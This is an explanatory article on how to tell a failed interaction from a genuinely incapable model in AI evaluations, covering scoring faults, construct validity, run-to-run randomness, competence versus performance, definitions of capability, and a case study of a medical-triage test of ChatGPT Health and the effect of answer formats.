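# Failed interaction or incapable model: telling them apart in AI evaluations

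## What a score from a conversation with an AI model can and cannot show

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models. To find out what a model can do, people give it tasks, score its answers and report the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that these scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment.

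A low score can have several causes. The model may be unable to do the task, but it may also have misunderstood the request, lacked a fact that only the user had, or given a good answer that the scoring rule rejected. The evaluation records a failure in every case. Evaluators usually want to know about capability, meaning what a model can do under stated conditions rather than what it did on one occasion (researchers define the term in competing ways). Drawing a conclusion about capability from a failed conversation requires an argument, which can go wrong in several places.

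### From conversation to number

A prompt is the text that a person or a test program sends to a model, and a turn is one message from either side. Many tests consist of one prompt and one reply, while others run for many turns, like a real conversation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, so that different people can run the same test on different models.

Some tests involve agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a database. The model chooses an action, and the surrounding software, called the scaffold, carries it out and returns the result as new text. The model then chooses again. An agent's score reflects both the model and the scaffold, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) stresses.

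In a test of an airline's customer-service agent, for example, the test software gives the agent the airline's rules and access to a bookings database. A second language model, the user simulator, plays a customer who wants to change a flight. The two exchange messages until the matter seems closed, and the software saves the exchange as a transcript. An automatic scorer, a program that gives a verdict without human review, then compares the database with the state it should be in. The agent's messages to the customer may not count at all, in which case it gets no credit for confirming a booking that does not exist. The scorer records a 1 or a 0 for each task, and the average is the score, so an agent that passes 31 of 50 tasks gets 62%.

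The simplest scorers check whether the answer exactly matches a stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of their scoring. This method is inexpensive and consistent, but it marks a correct answer wrong if it comes in an unexpected form. The review also found that 17.1% of the benchmarks used a language model as a judge for at least part of their scoring. Such a judge can handle varied wording but makes mistakes of its own. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, therefore recommends in its guide *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators compare the judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative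 sample.

These choices make up the interaction protocol: how many turns there are, what the model may ask, what form the answer must take and how the scorer treats it. Two teams can use the same tasks under different protocols and get different scores. There is no settled standard. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's January 2026 announcement of its draft guidance, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

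### A failure that one added fact removes

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can scale a recipe. The tester pastes in a recipe that serves four and takes 300 grams of rice, then asks, "How much rice do I need for dinner tonight?" The model answers 300 grams. The answer key has 450, because the tester was thinking of six diners, so the scorer records a failure. When the tester adds that six people are eating, the same model answers 450 grams and passes.

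The model could probably do the arithmetic all along. The requests differed in how much information they included, and in this test that difference is a confound, meaning a factor that varies along with the thing a tester wants to measure, so that people mistake its effect for that of the thing itself. This mistake is easy to make in a full benchmark. If the conversational questions tend to leave out the number of diners and the textbook-style ones include it, the model will score worse on the conversational ones, and a reader could conclude that it cannot do proportions in conversation.

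The model could also have asked how many people were coming. People disagree about whether its failure to ask counts against its capability, and the answer depends partly on whether the protocol allowed questions.

### Four sources of failure

A failed conversation can go wrong in four places.

1. The model cannot execute the task. A ward manager gives a model every nurse's free nights and all the staffing rules, and asks for a schedule. Nothing is missing from the request, and the schedule still puts one nurse on two wards at once.
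2. The model misreads what the user wants. A user pastes in a letter in French and writes "fix this", meaning the spelling. The model translates the letter into English.
3. The user withholds or misstates a fact, or does not take up a correct answer. A traveller asks for the last train on Saturday but is travelling on Sunday. Or the model names the right train, and the traveller trusts an old timetable instead.
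4. The protocol or the scorer blocks or misreads a good answer. A quiz program expects "15:30", the model writes "half past three in the afternoon", and the program marks it wrong.

The ward manager's case is a failure of task execution, which means solving a task once someone has stated it completely and correctly. The French letter is a failure of intent inference, which means working out from the conversation what task the user wants done.

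Telling these sources of failure apart takes some care. The conversation about the French letter contained enough to settle what the user wanted, so the misreading is the model's fault. The rice example is different because the number of diners can't be worked out from the recipe, however carefully the model reads it. Anthropic describes tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical computer work, that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the scoring tests checked one particular location. Those requests also left something out, but a script saved anywhere would have satisfied them, so the fault lies with the scorer.

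How often each source occurs depends heavily on the test, and the available counts do not provide a general breakdown. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language evaluation, sorted 5,808 wrong responses from three benchmarks. In 3,422, the model lacked the relevant knowledge or recalled it incorrectly, and in roughly 1,700 it had the knowledge but misapplied it. Both are failures of execution. The other 650, about one in nine, were mostly missing or invalid outputs and defective questions, which the researchers could not reliably attribute to either cause.

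*MonitrLLM* (2026) coded 194 conversations with users and found failures in 45. The most common type, with 15 cases, was the model misinterpreting or reframing the request. Only 7 cases were factual errors, but that count is likely too low because users do not always notice them. Although 45 failures is a small sample, it is some evidence that misreading the request is a common way for a conversation to fail.

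Faults on the user's side and in the test itself vary even more. Two annotators checked 194 conversations from *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a customer-service benchmark, for mistakes by the simulated user that could make even a flawless agent fail, such as invented identity details. They found such mistakes in only 4 conversations. In τ-Bench Airline, an older benchmark from the same family, Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Without those tasks, the share that agents passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged over 13 models. Some of that rise was inevitable because the researchers began their search for faults with tasks that almost no agent passed. However, they checked each suspect task by hand, and results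 on a task with a wrong answer key don't measure an agent's ability, no matter how many agents fail it.

Scoring faults can also have large effects. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. An Anthropic researcher then found, among other problems, that the scorer marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…". After repairs, the model scored 95%. The team had also moved to a less restrictive scaffold, so the 53-point rise can't be attributed to bad scoring alone.

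A conversation can score badly for several reasons at once. A user may forget to mention a deadline, the model may misread the incomplete request, and a strict scorer may reject the one part of the answer that was right. Users also catch some failures and miss others. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) labels such conversations "mixed" and gives the example of a user who corrects a factual error but overlooks that the model has dropped a requirement without saying so.

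When researchers assign one cause to each failure, the rule they use to choose it affects the result. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a test environment for AI assistants, attributes each failure to the earliest mistake that meaningfully caused it, and excludes runs that failed mainly because of missing outputs or faults in the test's own software. That is a sensible way to study a model's own errors, but the published percentages are therefore shares of the failures attributable to the model. A reader who takes them for shares of all failures will blame the model for too much.

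### Construct validity

The recipe test failed as a test of arithmetic because it also measured whether the model could guess the number of diners. Whether a test measures what its makers say it measures is called construct validity. The term comes from psychology, where researchers test for things such as personality that nobody can observe directly. Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it, and a metric that scores the task. In GSM8K, a well-known benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. At each step from the phenomenon to the score, other abilities can start to affect the result. GSM8K's creators noted that its problems are hard partly because of the reading comprehension they demand, so one cannot tell from the score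 alone whether a wrong answer came from the reading or the reasoning. Across the 445 benchmarks, 21.1% asked for structured output such as JSON, a strict format for data, and a model that has the answer can still fail by getting the format wrong. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence that their benchmark measured the intended thing.

One way to avoid misinterpreting a score is to claim less from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, from a construct, which needs indirect evidence. Accuracy on textbook linear algebra questions is a criterion, and a poor result on them is only one piece of evidence about the construct "mathematical reasoning".

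### Percentage points and repeated runs

A rise from 31% to 33% is an increase of two percentage points, but it also means about 6% more tasks passed, and the two figures are easy to confuse. On a 50-task test, a single task is worth two percentage points.

Small gaps of this kind are often due to chance. Models usually choose each piece of text partly at random, and a small difference early in a long task can lead an agent to take a different approach. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran agents ten times each on the same 500 software-repair tasks with nothing changed between runs. The best and worst runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent averaged 31.4%, with single runs ranging from 28.8% to 32.4%. If a developer reports one run at 31% and then, after some change to the agent, one run at 33%, the change may have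 had no effect. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Repeated runs also show what an average conceals. A score of 50% could come from an agent that always passes half the tasks, or from one that passes every task half the time. Two measures tell these apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passes a given task with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, then

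$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = p^k.$$

If an agent has a 75% chance of succeeding on each of three independent attempts, it has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once (pass@3) and about a 42% chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3). Pass@3 suits a user who can try again and recognise a good answer, while pass^3 suits an airline, which needs the agent to get every customer's booking right.

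How much a single failure tells you varies with the model and the test. *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, ran GLM-5.1, a mid-range model deliberately chosen for being somewhat unsteady, five times on each of 32 test points. On 16 of them, the model passed in some runs and failed in others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much steadier in *cua-speedrun* (2026), where it did 50 computer-use tasks five times each and got the same score in every run on 48 of them.

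A failure that recurs in every run is unlikely to be bad luck, but it can still come from any of the four sources. A model might well fail the recipe question a hundred times in a row if the question leaves out the number of diners. According to Anthropic, when the strongest models never pass a task over many attempts, the task is most often broken. Anthropic recommends that test makers write a reference solution for every task, a working answer that passes all the scorers, which proves the task can be done.

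## What it means to say that a model can do a task

Even with a reference solution, it may be hard to tell whether a particular model can do the task, partly because "can" has more than one meaning. A violinist with a broken wrist can play in the sense that she knows how, but not in the sense that she could perform tonight.

### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with that knowledge on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone gives an example in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip, while an English speaker who understands no Mandarin lacks competence in Mandarin.

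Observers see only performance, so psychologists who study infants try to remove demands from a test that could hide what the infants know. Babies drop their toys, which could mean that they don't know things fall. But they stare longer at an object floating with nothing under it than at one resting on a surface, so they probably drop toys because they have poor control of their hands.

Changing the test can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, but this may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to speech, so one project taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. His failure to learn the grammar is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak was.

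Firestone argues that machines deserve the same treatment. Some image classifiers made what looked like a bizarre error, confidently labelling a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such images with labels from the same list, people agreed with the machines more often than chance would predict. Firestone takes another failure to reflect a deep difference between people and machines. Nine image networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched. In this case, people and machines had the same two answers to choose from.

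Millière and Rathkopf (2024) argue in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* that researchers readily doubt that a language model's good score shows competence, but seldom doubt that a bad score shows a lack of it.

The opposite danger is that a defender can blame any failure on performance. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that researchers are often inconsistent, excusing people's grammatical slips as performance errors while expecting near-perfect accuracy from models. It might be fairer to excuse both or count both. The chimpanzee project suggests a sensible rule for either case, which is to name the supposed constraint, remove it and test again. An excuse that nobody can test this way should carry little weight.

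### Piaget's rows of tokens

Developmental psychologists had a version of this argument fifty years ago, over a test devised by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. In a demonstration filmed by JoVE, a publisher of videos about scientific methods, the experimenter lays out two rows of tokens, paired one to one, and asks the child whether one row has more or both have the same number. Then the experimenter says "Now, watch me", pushes the tokens of one row together and asks again. Many children under about seven say that the longer row now has more. Piaget concluded that they lacked conservation, the understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its arrangement changes.

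Two studies in 1974 questioned this conclusion. Susan Rose and Marion Blank suspected that repeating the question misled the children, since an adult who asks a child the same thing twice often wants a different answer. They left out the first question for some six-year-olds, and those children made fewer errors than the ones who were asked twice.

James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson varied who moved the tokens in a test of 80 children aged between four years two months and six years three months. In one condition, the experimenter rearranged a row on purpose, as Piaget had done. In the other, a "naughty" teddy bear escaped and disturbed the row, apparently by accident. When the change was deliberate, 13 children conserved, compared with 50 when it was accidental. JoVE reports a similar gap from its own demonstration, with 12% correct after the deliberate change and 62% after the accidental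 one.

McGarrigle and Donaldson argued that children use an adult's behaviour to work out what the adult means. An experimenter who says "watch me" and shortens a row draws attention to its length, so a child may take "more" to mean "longer". The child's wrong answer would then come from misreading the experimenter's intent, not from misunderstanding number.

In 1984, Judith Samuel and Peter Bryant repeated the one-question experiment with 252 children aged five to eight, using number, mass and volume. Six-year-olds averaged 5.7 errors in 12 trials when asked two questions and 4.3 when asked one. Age had a much larger effect. With two questions, average errors fell from 8.5 among five-year-olds to 1.7 among eight-year-olds. The standard two-question test therefore underestimated young children's ability, but it still detected a large difference between them and older children.

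Chris Moore and Douglas Frye raised a more damaging objection to the teddy bear in 1986. In the usual test "the same" is always the right answer, and a child who is busy watching a naughty bear might give it without attending to the tokens. Moore and Frye therefore added trials in which the number of tokens changed. Children did worse on these trials when the change seemed accidental, because they were more likely to miss it. Some of the 50 successes may therefore have been as misleading as the failures they replaced. When a test is made friendlier, it also needs trials on which the easy answer is wrong.

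### One case, several definitions

Suppose a host writes to a model, "I've got 38 guests and tables that seat six. How many tables should I put out?" The model divides, rounds down and answers 6, which leaves two guests without seats. A tester then asks, "What is the smallest whole number of six-seat tables that will seat 38 people?" The model answers 7. Each wording gets the same answer every time, although the host's message contained everything needed. Can the model solve the problem?

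Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose what philosophers call a conditional analysis. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it tried. Write $M$ for the model, $\varphi$ for the task, $q$ for a particular instance of it and $B$ for the background conditions, which include the wording of the prompt and the settings used to generate text. Then $M$ can do $\varphi$ if and only if

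$$\text{there is some } B \text{ in which, reliably across } q,\quad M \text{ tries to do } \varphi \text{ on } q \;\Rightarrow\; M \text{ succeeds}.$$

"Trying" here means only that aiming at $\varphi$ is the best explanation of the model's output. Harding and Sharadin suggest a test for this. The output should change when the tester alters something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the alteration doesn't matter.

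The tester can detect rounding down by changing the number of guests in the host's question from 38 to 36. The right answer drops from 7 to 6, but a model that rounds down answers 6 both times. Its output is better explained as counting full tables than as seating everyone, so the tester discards it as a non-attempt. A change from 38 to 44 would have missed this, since rounding down also gives a new answer there. With the restated wording, the model's answer does drop from 7 to 6. If it keeps succeeding with other numbers, it has the capability. Moore and Frye's changed trials served the same purpose with children.

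The condition about trying protects against false successes as well. A prompt that ordered the model to output 7 would produce the right answer for 38 guests, but the model would still output 7 for 36 guests, where 7 is wrong. However, the condition also lets a tester dismiss awkward failures as non-attempts, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of instances. Their analysis also has trouble with a model that never attempts some harmful task because of its safety training. The model might succeed if it tried, but it seems odd to say it can do the task. They suggest adding a requirement from the philosophy of action, that there must be something the model is actually likely to do that would lead it to succeed.

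*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, a 2021 OpenAI paper by Mark Chen and colleagues, introduced Codex, a model that writes computer programs. A model trained to continue text may continue bad code with more bad code, even if it could write good code. Codex performed worse when the code in its prompt contained subtle bugs than when it was correct, and the gap grew with model size.

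The paper's appendix counts a model as capable of a task if someone can get it to do the task by rewording the prompt, by a small amount of further training, or by another method that draws out an existing ability without adding a new one. It calls a failure "intent misalignment" if the model produces output B when the user would prefer output A, and the model is capable both of producing A and of telling when the user wants A from when the user wants B.

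The tables model meets the capability condition, because rewording the question was enough. Another experiment is needed to find out whether it meets the condition about telling users apart. The tester could show it messages from hosts who want everyone seated and from caterers who want to know how many tables they can fill, and ask which is which. If it sorts them correctly and still tells the host 6, it can do what the user wants but doesn't. If it can't sort them, it does lack an ability, namely understanding what hosts want.

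Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They list three kinds of auxiliary factor that can stop a competent model from succeeding:

- **Extra task demands.** Hu and Frank tested grammar by asking models which of two sentences was better English, such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They also simply compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, which often gave better results. Judging a sentence explicitly was an added task.
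- **Too little computation.** A model that must answer at once may fail a problem that it solves when it can write out intermediate steps.
- **Interference inside the network.** A small network trained on modular addition, the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face, can develop a general method while memorised answers continue to spoil its output.

How to interpret a failure on the tables problem depends on which competence the tester meant to measure. If the test is of arithmetic with remainders, working out that a host wants nobody left standing is an extra demand, and the failure is weak evidence about arithmetic. If the test is of helping people plan dinners, working this out is part of the task. The same disagreement has arisen over real tests. Lewis and Mitchell found that models did worse at letter-string analogies when the alphabet was scrambled, and took this as evidence against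 a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version required counting, which the models did badly. More data on the original test could not settle the dispute, because they disagreed about whether counting was part of the ability to reason by analogy.

Engineers' working definitions also disagree about the tables problem. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if average performance stays above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. By this standard the model lacks a robust capability, though the paper would call it "latent" and not "absent", since a better prompt brings it out. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) classifies individual tasks by the model's probability of success, so a tester who enters the two wordings as separate tasks would find that the model has a stable capability on one and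 that the other is nearly impossible for it. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, and a single failed item as "an observation rather than a diagnosis". The tester would have to try many hosts' questions before drawing a conclusion.

*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, reports separate numbers instead of choosing between such verdicts. "Natural" capability is the success rate when the model must handle a task's prerequisites itself, and "intrinsic" capability is the rate when the tester supplies them correctly. If understanding the host is a prerequisite, the tables model has low natural and high intrinsic capability, which seems the most informative way to describe it.

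Whether a model can do a task also depends on the resources a tester gives it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes ability as a curve of score against the money, time or tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) used. Perhaps the tables model would reread the host's message and answer 7 if it could reason for longer. The restatement would then have saved computation without supplying any understanding that the model lacked.

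### Three readings of "capable"

These definitions leave a choice about what the word should cover in a test of a conversational model.

On one reading, a model can do a task if it succeeds when the task is fully stated. The tables model is capable in this sense. The best argument for this reading is that when every model receives the same complete statement, differences in score can't come from one model having had clearer users. A developer also learns what to fix, since a model that can't do the arithmetic needs different work from one that misunderstands hosts. And a capability that only careful wording brings out can still matter a great deal, because a skilled user, including a malicious one, will find the wording. A model's failure on a clumsy request is therefore not good evidence that it couldn't help with a dangerous task. The claim that failures in conversations of several turns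 are not capability failures also relies on this reading.

The weakness is that restating a problem can involve solving most of it. The tester who wrote "smallest whole number" had already seen that the answer needed rounding up. A tester who restates a vague complaint about a slow computer as a precise fault in a named program has already diagnosed the problem.

**Executing the task and understanding ordinary users.** On this reading, the tables model is not capable. Defenders of this reading can argue that companies offer chat assistants to people who write like the host. Judging a pharmacist only on prescriptions that a colleague had rewritten would miss much of what makes a pharmacist competent. Harding and Sharadin's idea of a deployment-specific ability, for which the tester holds fixed whatever will stay fixed in use, lends the reading some support. If experts will never write the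 prompts, a model that needs an expert's wording may have the general ability but lack the specific one.

This reading requires the tester to specify the users. A score from tests with professional event planners would be weak evidence of how well the model works for first-time hosts, and an unchanged model could count as less capable once less experienced people started using it. That is acceptable if the score comes with a description of the users, but it is a serious problem if people treat the score as a fixed property of the model.

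**What user and model achieve together.** Suppose the host notices that six tables seat only 36, objects, and gets the right answer. The host and model have then succeeded together, even though the model made a mistake. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly. They argue that testing models alone steers developers towards replacing people, and that joint tests can measure qualities such as helpfulness directly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, also want the field to turn to evaluating human–AI teams. *CentaurEval* (2025) uses coding tasks designed so that neither a person nor an AI system does best working alone.

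The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page on the centaur project writes the team's performance as $Y = f(K, L)$, where $K$ is the computing budget and $L$ is minutes of human time. Setting one input to zero gives the score of the person alone, $f(0, L)$, or of the AI alone, $f(K, 0)$. The gain that a person gets from the model is then

$$f(K, L) - f(0, L).$$

Imagine 100 party-planning problems. The model solves 90 when an expert states them and 60 when it gets only the hosts' own words. Hosts solve 75 by themselves and 80 with the model. The three readings give scores of 90, 60 and 80, and the gain to the hosts is only 5. The formula is ambiguous because someone still has to write the request when there are no human minutes, so $f(K, 0)$ could be 90 or 60. Depending on which figure is used, the hosts either lower the model's score by 10 problems or raise it by 20. The third reading therefore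 still requires a choice between the first two.

Team scores have other drawbacks. A good user can make up for a poor model's weaknesses, studies with people are slow and expensive, and the lab's centaur evaluations are still in preparation. But for someone deciding whether to give a tool to a group of employees, the team's score is what matters.

None of these readings is the one correct meaning of "capable", but a tester can't measure one and report another. A score of 90 on expert statements doesn't show that the model can help hosts plan parties, and a score of 60 on hosts' messages doesn't show that it can't do division with remainders.

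### Writing the user's next message

If executing tasks and understanding users were one ability, models that improved at the first should also improve at the second. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*. Chat models learn from conversations in which markers separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The researchers had a model answer a question and then write the next message in the user's place. A second model judged whether that message was a genuine follow-up, such as a correction or a request for clarification that referred to the answer. They call what this measures "interaction awareness". The judge agreed with human annotators, who couldn't see its verdicts, in 90.5% of cases.

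One study tested 11 models whose weights anyone can download. Eight were from the Qwen3.5 family and had from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 41.6% for the smallest to 96.8% for the largest. The rate of genuine follow-ups never exceeded 1.0%, and the Qwen models most often just repeated the original question.

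Those figures come from a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next piece of text. They are weak evidence of two separate abilities, because a measure that stays near zero can't vary with anything else. The results at temperature 1, where the model chooses more randomly, are more useful. Follow-up rates on GSM8K then ranged from 3.3% to 22.0%, with no steady relation to model size. The smallest model had a follow-up rate of 13.7% and an accuracy of 41.6%, while a model with 122 billion parameters had a follow-up rate of 3.3% and an accuracy of 95.9%. So task accuracy is a poor guide to how a model does on this test.

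Further training could also raise one measure while lowering the other. The researchers trained the 2-billion-parameter model on collaborative conversations by two methods. Imitating example conversations raised its follow-up rate on GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, from 2.0% to 46.0%, but its GSM8K accuracy fell from 62.9% to 40.3%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, raised the follow-up rate to only 9.1% but raised accuracy to 67.4%. The drop in accuracy after imitation may be ordinary forgetting caused by training on a small set of examples. Since reinforcement learning improved both scores, improving one ability need not weaken the other.

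It is less clear that the test measures understanding of users. Someone who has just received a correct answer to a school problem may have nothing to add, yet moving to a new question counts as a failure. Context also makes a large difference. The same 2-billion-parameter model, before any extra training, produced genuine follow-ups in 36.7% of cases when it continued real conversations about health. For another model, GLM-4.7, cutting off the end of the assistant's answer raised the rate on GSM8K from 1.0% to 55.0%, presumably because this left something obvious to say. If the low rates came from a lasting inability to anticipate users, changing the context should not raise them so easily.

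Writing the user's message may itself be an extra task demand, in Millière and Rathkopf's terms. A model could understand what the user wants and still repeat the question when made to write as the user, because its training conversations usually began that way. Shekkizhar and colleagues accept that their claims concern what models produce, not everything they know. They also leave open whether a higher follow-up rate makes a model more useful. A stronger test of whether there are two separate abilities would give the same models the same tasks, once fully stated and once in users' own words, and check whether the follow-up rate predicts how much each model's performance drops when the tasks are in users' words.

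## Answer formats, test instructions and the wording of the request

A tester can vary the wording of a task, the instructions given with it and the rules for the answer. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how much these choices had affected a widely reported test of medical triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care).

### Thirty-three responses out of 64

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chat assistant for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios and turned each into two vignettes, or short patient descriptions. One gave only symptoms and history, while the other added measurements such as blood results. Three doctors then rated each vignette's urgency: A for monitoring at home, B for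 seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24–48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the doctors did. The figure represents 33 of 64 responses to four vignettes, which were all the vignettes in the main test for which D was the only acceptable answer. Each described either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures.

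The researchers entered each of four vignettes in 16 variants, which produced 64 responses. The variants changed the patient's race or gender, mentioned an obstacle to getting care, or added that family or friends had played down the symptoms. One of the journal's reviewers objected that the model has not really faced 64 tests if such changes hardly affect its answers.

The results also depended on which emergencies were tested. After the reviewer questioned the small sample, the researchers added cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, and ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses to them. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17.2%. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that the model recognises textbook emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness is likely to progress. Many readers will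 have come across a broader claim. Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that the chatbot failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that clinicians thought needed it. The blog post *AI health tools for the general public fall short* (2026) repeated the figure without mentioning how the model had to answer.

The prompt told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, to explain its advice in at most 150 words, to choose exactly one letter and to state its confidence. The model had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. According to Medical Economics, an OpenAI spokesperson objected that the company had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for a single recommendation from a single prompt.

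A reviewer had also suggested letting the model answer in its own words. In their published response, Ramaswamy and colleagues say they forced a letter deliberately, to make results reproducible and leave less to interpretation. They accept that this may suppress hedged advice, and report that they tried no other wording. They also argue that 51.6% is probably a lower bound, because real patients write less complete and organised messages than doctors do. That would follow if every difference from real use made the test easier, but the forced letter might have made it harder.

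### One asthma case, two answer formats

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of this possibility. For Study 1, a doctor on the research team directed language models to write 17 new cases. Five models received the cases both in an exam-style prompt similar to the original one and as patient-style messages that they could answer freely. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% with the patient-style messages.

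To find out which part of the prompt mattered, the researchers changed one part at a time on a diabetic ketoacidosis case and an asthma case. GPT-5.2 gave the right answer in 5 of 10 runs when it had to choose a letter. Adding an instruction to ignore outside knowledge, a ban on clarifying questions or a 150-word limit left it at 5 of 10. When it could answer in free text, it was right in all 10 runs.

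They then ran the asthma case 25 times in each format, with identical medical content. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to choose a letter, but always did in free text. GPT-5.2's correct answers rose from 4 with letters to 25 in free text, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 6 to 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 answered correctly all 25 times in both formats.

For the first three models, the failures when answering with a letter are therefore poor evidence that they couldn't recognise the emergency. The free-text successes also call for some caution, because a model that sent everyone with asthma to hospital would score 25 out of 25 on this case, just as a child who always answers "the same" passes Piaget's standard test. Repeating one case 25 times shows that the result is stable, but not that it extends to other cases.

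In the paper's first version, from March 2026, the researchers made a stronger claim. In the title, they attributed triage failure to the evaluation format and "not model capability", and in the text they presented natural interaction as a way to "rescue" triage performance. After a second study, they withdrew that general claim and weakened the title.

### Four formats for the original cases

Study 2 used the 60 vignettes that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released. Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote each one as a message that a patient might send, keeping all the facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the team replaced eight of them. Six models then received the cases in four formats:

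| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with all the original instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, patient-style messages answered in free text did worse than the original prompt. Neither the patient-style wording nor the free-text format was enough on its own to cause the drop. Removing the answer instructions from the original wording left overall accuracy almost unchanged, at 80.6% against 81.4% for the original prompt on matching runs. Patient-style wording raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points when the models answered with a letter, but lowered it by 1.9 points when they answered in free text.

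These gaps are small, and the statistical tests treated responses to related vignettes as independent, so the reported p-values understate the uncertainty. The largest gap in accuracy, between 78.7% and 84.4% for the same patient-style messages, is the most convincing. The differences in under-triage are much larger, but they are based on the same four vignettes and two illnesses as the original 51.6%.

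Several things could explain why the direction reversed. Some of the natural messages in Study 1 left out measurements, whereas Study 2 kept every fact. Study 1 removed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, along with the answer format, so it could not separate their effects. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give most weight to scoring. A program can read a letter answer directly, but someone has to decide which letter a paragraph of advice corresponds to.

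The effect of a forced letter also depends on the case, since it seems to have hurt GPT-5.2 on one asthma case and helped it on another. With a forced letter, the model usually failed the asthma case that the team had written for Study 1. On the original symptoms-only asthma vignette, with the original prompt, it chose the emergency department in all 16 variants. When the researchers removed the answer instructions from that vignette, the judges placed its advice one level lower in both repeats.

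### "Be seen today" on a four-point scale

Two language models judged the free-text answers in Study 2, with instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about what to do if things changed. On the four emergency vignettes, 48 of their 96 verdicts were below D, and all 48 were C.

The answers to the DKA vignette without blood results show what such a C could mean. The models typically told the patient that this looked like DKA and advised them to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The scale goes from "within 24–48 hours" straight to "now", so no letter fits this advice well. When the models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

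A keyword search of the 720 free-text answers to patient-style messages suggested that 60% made the advice to go to hospital depend on information the model did not have, and that 37% asked the patient a question. If a test ends after one reply, such a question has to be treated as the model's final answer.

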